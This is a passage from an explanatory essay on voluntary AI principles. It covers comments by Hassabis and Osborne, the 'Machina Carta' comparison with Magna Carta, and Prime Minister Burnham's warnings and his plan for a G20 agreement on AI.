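Hassabis gave Russell something of an indirect reply when he told Reuters that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to human questions that he considered in some ways more important, such as which values people want to live by. Those questions matter, and no regulator could answer them. But regulation exists partly because a company with excellent values can still release a dangerous model when its rival is about to.

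His other remarks went further than the principles. He said that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right", that the time left to do so was shrinking, and that research on safety and security needed about ten times the resources and talent. He also said people should build AI as a tool and not as a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity", although Ditchley had said the principles could not resolve what form AI should ultimately take. Osborne spoke of making sure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, that commits OpenAI to slowing down whenever its safety work falls behind.

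Supporters can also argue that public promises are useful even when nobody enforces them. Thesis9 gives the example of a company that welcomes the principles and later removes any way to appeal to a human. Journalists and campaigners could quote the principles against it. This works best for visible failures, such as a missing appeal process, and badly when a company fails a safety test in private, because outsiders may never hear of it.

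The Times called the document a "Machina Carta", after the charter of 1215 that limited the power of King John. Magna Carta did have a means of enforcement, a council of 25 barons who could seize the king's castles if he broke his word. But the Pope annulled it within about ten weeks, and it became important only because later kings reissued it and people kept citing it. Supporters of the principles can therefore take some comfort from the comparison, provided governments eventually turn the principles into law.

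Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on Monday 30 November, four days before the reception, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Reuters reported him saying that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", whereas AP reported him saying that AI had already reached it. A change usually becomes hard to reverse after a tipping point, so Reuters' version leaves time to act. Burnham evidently thought there was still time, since AP also reported that he warned of "significant harm" if developers and governments did not act quickly.

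Unlike the King, Burnham could propose a remedy. Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency, and he wanted to use it to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Politico's report, as cited by Thesis9, he had himself warned that waiting until then would be too slow.
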